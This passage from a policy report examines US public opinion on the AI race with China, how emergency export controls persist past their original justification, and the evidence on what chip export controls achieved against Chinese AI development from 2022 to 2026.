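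Respondents to that question may not have felt they were giving up much. They were told only that America could "potentially" lose its lead, and few Americans think it has a lead to lose. In Pew's survey, 12 percent said the United States was more advanced in AI, 36 percent said China was, 18 percent called them equal, and a third weren't sure.

This belief is mistaken, but it isn't new. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked some people to rate American AI research and others to rate China's. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 52 percent rated Chinese research as above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of American research. Trump has repeatedly claimed that America leads everybody, but evidently most people aren't convinced.

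Views also differ widely by party and age. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The share was 56 percent among people aged 65 and over and 26 percent among those under 30. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China's. It inferred that the worry came from feelings about China in general. That is plausible, but the survey can't rule out that other differences between people who know a lot about AI and people who don't explain the result.

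People's behavior may be a better guide to their views than their answers to pollsters. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores in January 2025.

### Testing the message

A survey can measure whether people agree with the race narrative, but to find out whether hearing it changes their minds, researchers need an experiment. Zhang and Dafoe included one in their 2018 survey. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. The others each read one of these short news articles:

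- a national security official urging America to invest heavily and stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking giving a similar warning, and calling for AI to serve all of humanity.

Everyone then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

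On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated. Only Musk's warning made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The official's call to stay ahead of China changed very little.

This is weak evidence that the race narrative fails to persuade, because even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment tested only what an extra article adds to the narrative. The result for Musk is also less solid than it looks. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons, and with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one even if no article had any effect. It is also odd that Hawking's similar warning had so little effect. Few of the 2018 participants had ever used anything like today's AI.

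A newer experiment is much larger but addresses a different question. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China and the United States, in December 2025. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal randomly put safety or innovation first, government or companies in charge, and national or international rules in place, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

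People chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, people slightly preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers may be protecting their countries' position.

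None of the proposals mentioned a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would still put safety first after hearing that China was about to win. A direct test would give one group an article about the race and another an article about AI that did not mention China, then ask both about a specific measure, such as a ban on chip sales or a delay for safety tests. It would also help to include legislators and officials, whose agreement matters most for an export control. In the seven-country study, well-paid and highly educated managers and professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

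## Whether emergency controls outlast the emergency

A government may need public alarm to win support for a new control, but it can usually keep an existing control without new approval. Critics of emergency framing therefore worry about entrenchment, in which a control remains after the reason for it has weakened or gone.

A government can keep its general power to restrict exports, or it can keep a particular restriction, such as a ban on selling a certain chip to China. The United States has had the general power almost continuously since 1940, but many of its particular restrictions have loosened or disappeared.

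### How a temporary measure stays

A declared national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a signed notice. In June 2012 the Obama administration failed to publish the notice in time to renew an emergency about uranium from old Russian warheads. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) reports that the president declared a new emergency four days after the old one lapsed.

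A control also benefits some people financially. Officials are employed to run the licensing system, lawyers and consultants are paid to guide companies through it, and some manufacturers face one fewer competitor. These people can defend the control sincerely, since they mostly see the cases that justify it.

Lifting a control is also risky for the official who does it. Suppose a chip ban costs the country $500 million and no longer does much good. If an official lifts it, there is a 2 percent chance that the chips end up in a Chinese weapon and do $5 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The country would be $400 million better off on average. But the official gets none of that money and has a 2 percent chance of ending his career, so he leaves the ban in place.

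Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders who don't know why a control exists can't tell when the reason has gone.

The economist Robert Higgs made the best-known general argument of this kind in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He studied American wars and depressions and described a ratchet in which government grows during a crisis and then shrinks, but not to its former size. The Mises Institute's page about the book calls this the dominant account of the effect, though the institute shares his distrust of government. Higgs thought that crises change what people expect government to do, and that officials prefer commands to taxes because the cost of a command is harder to see. Export controls fit this well, since lost sales never appear in a budget.

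It is hard to know what would have happened without the crisis. If government spending rises from 10 percent of the economy to 30 percent in a war and then falls to 15 percent, the war seems to have added 5 points. But if spending would have reached 15 percent anyway, the war had no lasting effect. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), pointed to Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression but still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (Durevall and Henrekson, 2011) tests the ratchet on Swedish and British data going back to the early nineteenth century.

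Total spending is a poor guide to whether individual controls last. After the Second World War, America ended rationing and most price controls within about two years but kept its export controls. This may be because rationing affected every shopper, while very few voters apply for export licences.

### An emergency about an expired law

Congress let the president control exports of military equipment in 1940 and of civilian goods in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress kept these powers in place after the war because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices. By 1949 the main reason for the controls was the Soviet Union. The Export Control Act of that year was due to expire in 1951, but Congress renewed it for almost 20 years with few changes. In the 1990s the emphasis moved to weapons of mass destruction, and later to China.

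The fact that the power lasted so long doesn't prove that officials kept it without a good reason, though someone suspicious of government will think they were looking for new reasons to keep it. The Soviet Union was a military rival, and Iraq did buy equipment for a secret nuclear programme.

Later export laws also had expiry dates, and from the 1970s Congress often failed to renew them in time. Presidents then kept the controls going with emergency powers. At first they used a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies, which Congress had extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. According to Little, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four outdated emergencies were still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933.

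Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Under IEEPA, a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can block or regulate almost any transaction in which a foreigner has an interest, but must report to Congress. A House report described emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief", but neither act defines the term.

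In 1983 the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired, and President Reagan became the first president to use IEEPA to fill such a gap. He declared that foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods was a threat "in light of the expiration" of the act, so the emergency was partly that Congress had not renewed the law.

The act lapsed again in 1994, and President Clinton declared another emergency. Congress revived the act in November 2000, partly to raise the penalties for breaking it, and President George W. Bush ended Clinton's emergency the following April. The act expired once more that August, so Bush declared a new emergency. Apart from those ten months, American controls on dual-use exports depended on emergency powers for nearly 24 years.

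There was no sudden danger in 1994 or 2001, but Congress was divided between members who wanted to help exporters and members who wanted stricter controls. The Senate passed a new export law by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but the House never did. Neither side had to compromise because the emergency kept the controls in force. Courts mostly accepted this, though in 2005 a federal judge ruled that a president could not use emergency powers to revive the old rules on conspiracy.

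The Export Control Reform Act gave the controls a permanent basis on 13 August 2018. The law firm Steptoe wrote that most of the act was not meant to change the existing system, and it carried over the rules already in force, as the U.S. Code shows. On the same day, President Trump renewed the emergency declared in 2001 over the expiry of the old act, as WorldECR (2018) reported. Congress had left three sections of that act in place, all concerned with sanctions, and told the president to enforce them through IEEPA. Presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, most recently in August 2026, according to the House of Representatives' *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026).

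The controls changed during those years. From 2009 the Obama administration moved less sensitive goods off the list of military items and made it easier to sell to friendly countries. Between 2010 and 2018 the number of licence cases at the Departments of State and Commerce fell from 104,133 to 71,294. Nearly all of these changes happened under the declared emergency.

Ordinary law had also kept the controls in force, from 1949 to 1969. Congress renewed the 1949 act at least seven times, and each renewal gave members a chance to change it. Under emergency law, the president could extend the controls with a signature, and Congress no longer had to vote.

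### How long declared emergencies last

By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 of them were still in force, according to Casey and colleagues. These emergencies last more than nine years on average, and newer ones last longer:

| Decade of declaration | Average length by January 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1980s | 4 years |
| 1990s | 11 years |
| 2000s | 15 years |

The last figure can still rise, because many of those emergencies haven't ended. The oldest, which President Carter declared in 1979 after Iranians seized the American embassy, is still in force.

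But if we leave out emergencies that presidents declared to impose sanctions, the average falls to three years. Casey and colleagues think sanctions emergencies may last longer because the government's authority to freeze a foreigner's money usually ends with the emergency, so ending it would release the money. Ending a hurricane or epidemic emergency has no comparable consequence. Emergency measures therefore tend to last when something valuable depends on them, not because of the declaration alone. In this respect, export controls are more like sanctions than hurricane relief.

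Congress has little power to end an emergency against the president's wishes. The 1976 act let the two houses do so by a simple majority, but after a Supreme Court ruling in 1983 the president could veto their decision. Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency on the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution. Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19, and President Biden signed that resolution. The law requires each house to consider every emergency every six months, but no member proposed ending one under IEEPA until 2023, when five attempts failed in the House. The Senate voted in April 2025 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, but both houses must pass such a resolution.

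Courts can still limit what a president does under an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, the American Society of International Law reported. In 2020 Trump tried to ban the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat under an emergency about communications technology. Judges blocked the bans, and Biden withdrew them in 2021. The emergency remained in force, and Trump renewed it in May 2026 (*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information*, Federal Register, 2026).

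Another current emergency, which Biden declared in August 2023, is directly about advances by "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies. It allows the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies. Trump renewed it in August 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026). Congress had put similar limits into ordinary law in December 2025, though the Treasury needed time to write the new rules. The emergency has no obvious end, since China will presumably keep advancing.

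### Encryption

For most of the Cold War, armies and spies were the main users of encryption, and the State Department licensed its export as a munition, like tanks and missiles. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users needed it too. The US government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so it readily approved only weak versions for export.

Exported software was usually limited to 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible keys of that length, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities. Companies often made a strong product for Americans and a weak "export-grade" one for everyone else.

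Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent study of encryption policy. The council's committee reported in 1996 that the country would be better off with wider use of encryption and recommended looser controls. Thirteen of the 16 members had received security clearances, yet the committee concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified information.

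In November 1996 Clinton used the export-control emergency of 1994 to move commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. An emergency power can therefore loosen a control as well as tighten it. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

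The United States loosened its export controls on encryption even though the original reason for them remained: American intelligence agencies still wanted to read foreign messages. By then, foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, American companies were losing sales, and a federal appeals court panel had ruled in 1999 that source code could be protected speech. Some requirements remain, including reviews and reports for certain products.

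The weak ciphers lasted longer than the policy. Many websites and browsers still supported them in 2015, largely to stay compatible with older software. That March, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which affected about 37 percent of websites with certificates that browsers trusted. A related flaw called Logjam, announced in May, affected 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites. Both could expose private connections to eavesdroppers, and many of the people at risk were Americans, whom the controls were meant to protect.

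AI chips could have a similar problem. In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. A later Congress could repeal such a law quickly, but any security flaw in the tracking system might remain in chips all over the world.

### What the abandoned controls had in common

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and gave companies 120 days before most of it applied. Nvidia, several cloud companies, and the governments of countries whose chip purchases it limited objected. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. By then a new president had taken office, so officials could blame his predecessor for the rule instead of having to defend a mistake of their own.

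The government never enforced the rule, but its text stayed on the books for another 18 months. When BIS formally removed it in November 2026, it kept a licence exemption for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made computing products, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

| Measure | How long it lasted | Who lost by it | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
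| AI Diffusion Rule | About 4 months before BIS dropped it, 22 months on paper | Chip and cloud companies, foreign governments | BIS |
| Order against Anthropic's models, 2026 | 18 days | Anthropic and its customers | Department of Commerce |
| Encryption as a munition | Decades, until 1996 | Software companies, banks, privacy groups | The president |
| Satellites as arms | 15 years | Satellite makers | The president, but only after Congress let him |
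| Emergency over the export law | 25 years so far | Hardly anyone | The president |

The abandoned restrictions all hurt companies that could organise and show what they were losing. Hardly anyone loses money because the 2001 emergency exists, so nobody campaigns to end it. How long a control lasts also depends on who can lift it. Satellite makers complained for years, but the president could do little until Congress changed the law.

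These are a handful of well-known cases, and an organised industry does not always win. Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, has opposed the chip controls on China since 2022, but most of them remain. The controls are newer than the satellite rules were when Congress relaxed them, so it is too early to call them permanent.

Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, have a mixed record. The one in the Export Administration Act did not end the controls, because presidents could continue them under IEEPA. But after the attacks of September 2001, Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. At first it mostly renewed them. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government had used one of them to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. After several renewals in all, Congress let three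 of the powers lapse in March 2020.

### Designing a control that can end

*Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the government watchdog group POGO, proposes that an emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it, with a new vote required every year after that. The president would also have to estimate how long the emergency will last. This would reverse the current default, which lets a president keep an emergency in force with a veto. However, several bills to limit emergencies exempt those under IEEPA, so they would not affect the investment limits on Chinese AI. To be effective, a sunset clause in an export law would have to forbid the president from continuing the controls under emergency powers.

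Published criteria let companies and Congress check whether a control still makes sense, but only if the agency sticks to them. When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, it claimed that its rules had forbidden some chip rentals to Chinese companies since 2023. National Law Review expected this to surprise many companies, which had thought their rentals were legal.

When the evidence for a control is secret, independent reviewers with clearances can read it and publish a conclusion, as happened in the encryption study. The reviewers should not work for the agency that runs the control or the companies that pay for it.

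The most direct remedy is a test for removing the control. For example, BIS could promise to stop controlling a chip once Chinese factories make 500,000 equally good ones a year. Existing regulations contain a weaker version. If BIS refuses a licence, the exporter can present evidence that a comparable product is available elsewhere in sufficient quantity, and BIS may then reverse its decision. This leaves the exporter to prove the case and doesn't guarantee that the control will end.

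| Current or recent measure | Expiry date | Published criteria | Independent review | Test for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | None | Broad aims | Courts have little power to review BIS's decisions | None |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | None in A&O Shearman's summary | Yes, including a limit on computing power | Public comments, which go to BIS itself | None in the same summary |
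| Emergency on sensitive technologies, 2023 | Yearly, but the president can renew it | No definition of an emergency | None required | None |
| Order against Anthropic's models, 2026 | None made public | None made public | None made public | None made public |

The 2018 act says the government must keep evaluating how controls affect America's technological leadership, but it sets no date by which a control must pass that evaluation or end.

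An expiry date could slow China's efforts to replace the chips it can no longer buy, though supporters of denial might object that it tells China how long it has to wait. A Chinese investor considering a new chip factory would have to worry that Nvidia's best chips might return to the market in three years and take the factory's customers, so fewer investors would take the risk. But investors would have to believe that the control might end, and Washington's record of routine renewals gives them little reason to.

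## The measured effects of chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Deciding when to end a chip control requires knowing what it achieves. After four years of controls, there is good evidence that Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, but it is much harder to tell how far the shortage has set back their models.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model takes both, because thousands of chips have to work together. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the slower data exchange.

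In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of how quickly chips exchanged data with a test of performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been using middlemen. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough to sell in China but had fast memory, so it ran trained models well. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory itself, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

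Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. On ChinaTalk in January 2025, Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule was partly a response to this. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy almost freely, dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, could buy up to a national cap, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy nothing. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025 without replacing it, and Chinese companies continued to rent chips abroad.

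The US government repeatedly changed its policy on direct chip sales to China. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* rates as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review. But Beijing blocked most imports of the H200.

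BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries also need a licence for advanced chips, wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres owned by others, which the November 2026 rule restricts.

### What the November rule allows

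The rule measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. A supplier needs a licence if a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, so at most 757 H100s are within the limit. National Law Review calculates that the limit for Nvidia's newer B300 is 223 chips.

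DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or five months on 757 H100s. The threshold therefore allows companies to train a model like the one that alarmed Washington in January 2025, but Chinese companies are now working on models several times larger.

The rule counts linked data centres as one, so a company can't get around the limit by spreading its chips over several buildings. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner trains a model and supplies it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Computing that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as software that picks the next video, is exempt. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

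Two other parts of the rule target chips that reach China physically or that Chinese companies design. One applies the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia to Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as well. The other gives foreign factories fewer ways to certify that a chip they make for a Chinese designer isn't meant for a data centre.

### How much computing power China has

China publishes no count of its AI chips, so researchers add up the chips it has made, imported, smuggled and rented. They convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, put the total at 4.6 million in October 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. The Hindustan Times gives IFP's breakdown by source.

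The newsletter ChinaTalk has published two estimates, one in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in April and the other in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in November. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) have published estimates for smuggling alone.

| Estimate | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, for 2024 | – | – | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |
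| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | – | – | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000, or about a third of the total |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | – |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | – | About a fifth | – |

ChinaTalk cut its estimate of the rented share from more than a third to a fifth in seven months, mainly because it used a new model to calculate it. It estimates that rented chips provide a larger share, a third, of the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk warns that its figures are illustrative.

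The range for smuggling is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. Epoch AI ran many simulations based on cases in which chips disappeared from legitimate supply chains and on the amounts that dealers in China offered for sale. In one such case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. By contrast, the monitoring group C4ADS, which counted only shipments whose records named the chips, found $13.4 million worth routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

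If an H100-equivalent costs a smuggler $25,000, Epoch AI's median estimate comes to about $16 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth. The estimate is about 16 times the first figure and a sixth of the second.

If IFP's figures are right, more than two-fifths of China's computing power comes from two channels that American officials never meant to leave open, so the controls have been much weaker in practice than on paper. They may still have caused a shortage. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to IFP.

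### How far behind the models are

In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models. Epoch AI later calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. At the end of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models from any country at four to eight months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that in the autumn of 2026 Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicts that the gap will reach as much as nine months.

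These estimates compare different models on different tests, so a difference of a month or two means little. They show no steady growth in the lag as the rules got stricter. But a constant lag in months can still mean a growing difference in ability if the leaders are improving faster than they used to.

China's lag behind America in AI is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power should need four halvings, or 32 months, to catch up. The actual lag is about a fifth of that. Part of the reason is that no single American company has all of America's chips. Chinese developers also learn from published research and from the answers of American models, and some of them use computing power very efficiently.

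In July 2025 the chip shortage showed more in how Chinese models ran than in how they scored. Moonshot's Kimi K2 rose to the top of the leaderboards, and within days Moonshot was apologising for how slowly the model ran. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes dropped connections and usage limits at Chinese companies. It also suggests that the shortage helps explain why these companies publish their models' weights, since foreign companies with plenty of chips can then run the models for them.

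By late 2026 the controls were affecting the training of new models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all the chips it rents abroad. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027.

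The November rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that Zhipu had missed its date, so the missed date should not be counted as an effect of the rule. One of Reuters's sources partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Those defences have also slowed Moonshot, which denies that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. The 12-month figure for Moonshot is a forecast that assumes the rule works perfectly.

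### How many chips China can make

David Feith, a former American official who supports the controls, cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would make 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4 percent of the processing power of those Nvidia ships. Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

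Huawei depends on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, whose factories are short of advanced machines. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former White House official Chris McGuire argued in 2025 that Huawei was probably stuck with 7-nanometre manufacturing, several generations behind the manufacturing used for Nvidia's chips. Huawei can package two processors together as one chip, but it can't fit many more transistors into the same space.

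Memory may be an even tighter limit. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a kind of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies began to ship in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Epoch AI considers the shortage of such memory the main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips. The shortage is the best evidence that an export control is holding China back, because Chinese chipmakers would buy better memory from South Korean companies if they could.

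Huawei looks much stronger when measured by market share. Its share of the Chinese market for AI processors reached a fifth in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of that market in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But the domestic share can rise because foreign supply has fallen. If Chinese buyers get 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones in one year, then 45 domestic and 5 foreign ones in another, the domestic share rises from 40 to 90 percent while the total number of new chips halves. One has to look at the total supply to know whether China is replacing the foreign chips it lost.

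There are also signs of progress. Huawei now plans to release its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Even if the chip is good, Huawei still has to make millions of them. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

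### What controls cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates the cost to 156 American suppliers when the Department of Commerce put their Chinese customers on a restricted list. In the weeks around the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent more than the market's movements would explain. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion.

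The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell compared with similar companies. Many suppliers dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, they did not make up for the losses with new customers in America or friendly countries. But they did not significantly cut their capital spending, so the study gives little support to the fear that controls make American companies stop investing.

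These announcements date from 2010 to 2022 and concerned particular customers, so the $130 billion is not the cost of the AI chip rules. A supplier of ordinary electronics that loses a big customer has spare goods to sell, but AI chips have recently been scarce. An American company can sell H200s to China only after showing that the sales won't leave American buyers short, a condition that makes sense only if there aren't enough chips for everyone. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips it can't sell to China to other buyers, so the ban costs it little. That cost would rise if the shortage ended.

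The study also found that the targeted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from foreign companies that the controls didn't cover. One of these was ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, whose sales to China rose for several years until the Dutch government barred it from exporting some of its machines.

### What China would have done without the controls

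The effect of the controls is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made without them, so neither its progress nor its lag alone shows whether they worked. Suppose the best Chinese models trail by seven months. If they would have trailed by three months with free access to chips, the controls added four months to the gap. If they would have trailed by seven, the controls did not change it. If they would have trailed by ten, because companies with plenty of chips would never have learned to economise, the controls helped China by narrowing the gap by three months.

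Supporters of the controls must assume that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought many more chips and used them to make better models. Good evidence supports the first assumption. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for permission to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. According to ChinaTalk, these chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that China rents abroad. The two companies may have asked for more than they needed, hoping to get some of it, but Tencent's president has said that a lack of chips will slow the training of its models.

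The second part is less certain, since Chinese developers lack revenue as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Moonshot and Zhipu would therefore still have much less computing power than their American competitors if the US lifted all its chip controls.

Critics of the controls usually assume that the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* makes this case, using DeepSeek as its main example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also argues that AI has outgrown a policy based on hardware. But American companies have strong reasons to save computing power too, and can use what they save to build larger models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive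 Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that frontier developers need both efficient methods and many chips.

Even if the critics are right, America should not necessarily lift the controls now. Engineers who learned to economise under the ban would keep their better methods after it ended, and they would have more chips too. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against imposing the ban in 2022 than for ending it today.

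The campaign against distillation makes the latest figures harder to interpret. If a Chinese company could no longer copy American models' answers and also had fewer chips, its models would fall further behind, but the size of the gap alone wouldn't show how much each restriction had contributed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the effects of the two restrictions should appear at different times. Limits on distillation mostly affect the later stage of training, when developers refine a model for particular tasks, so they should soon slow minor updates. Limits on computing power affect the long first stage and should delay flagship models. Zhipu's case doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its delayed model is a flagship and distillation was one of the reported problems.

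Comparing Chinese companies with each other might work better. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two during 2027, the remote-access rule is a likely cause. If all four fall behind equally, the limits on distillation would be a better explanation. However, four companies are a very small sample, and any of them could fall behind for unrelated reasons.

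### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, although Jensen Huang and other critics say that the controls drove China to build one. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its "Made in China 2025" programme set ambitious targets for domestic production. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. Earlier American measures, especially the blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019, caused some of the urgency after 2018, but the plans of 2014 and 2015 came before those measures too.

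China lacked willing customers for its domestic AI chips. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Whatever the government wanted, companies had no reason to buy a worse domestic chip and rewrite their software for it until the controls gave them one. Alibaba now expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its own subsidiary, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Huang is probably right in this respect.

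Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would have pushed companies toward domestic chips even without American controls. In August 2025, weeks after Washington allowed the H20 again, Chinese officials warned companies not to buy it. They then kept out most H200s to protect the market for domestic chips, but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent and often ignored smuggling. Beijing seems to want its leading companies to have American chips for now, and Huawei to get as many other customers as possible.

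This supports Amodei's claim that America can't keep China dependent by selling to it. A critic can answer that Beijing became so determined to end its dependence only because the 2022 controls showed that Washington might cut it off at any time. Nobody can test this by rerunning 2022 without the controls, but if the critic is right, selling H200s now would not undo the damage.

For now, though, SMIC and CXMT have enough buyers but lack advanced machines and know-how, which the controls on chip-making equipment are meant to deny them. As long as those controls hold, a ban on chips mostly makes Chinese companies compete for a limited domestic supply. If SMIC and CXMT overcome their manufacturing problems, they will have customers whose software already runs on Chinese hardware. Chan expects this sequence to widen the gap between Chinese and American models in the near term and make the Chinese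 industry harder to hurt later.

### Forecasts for the November rule

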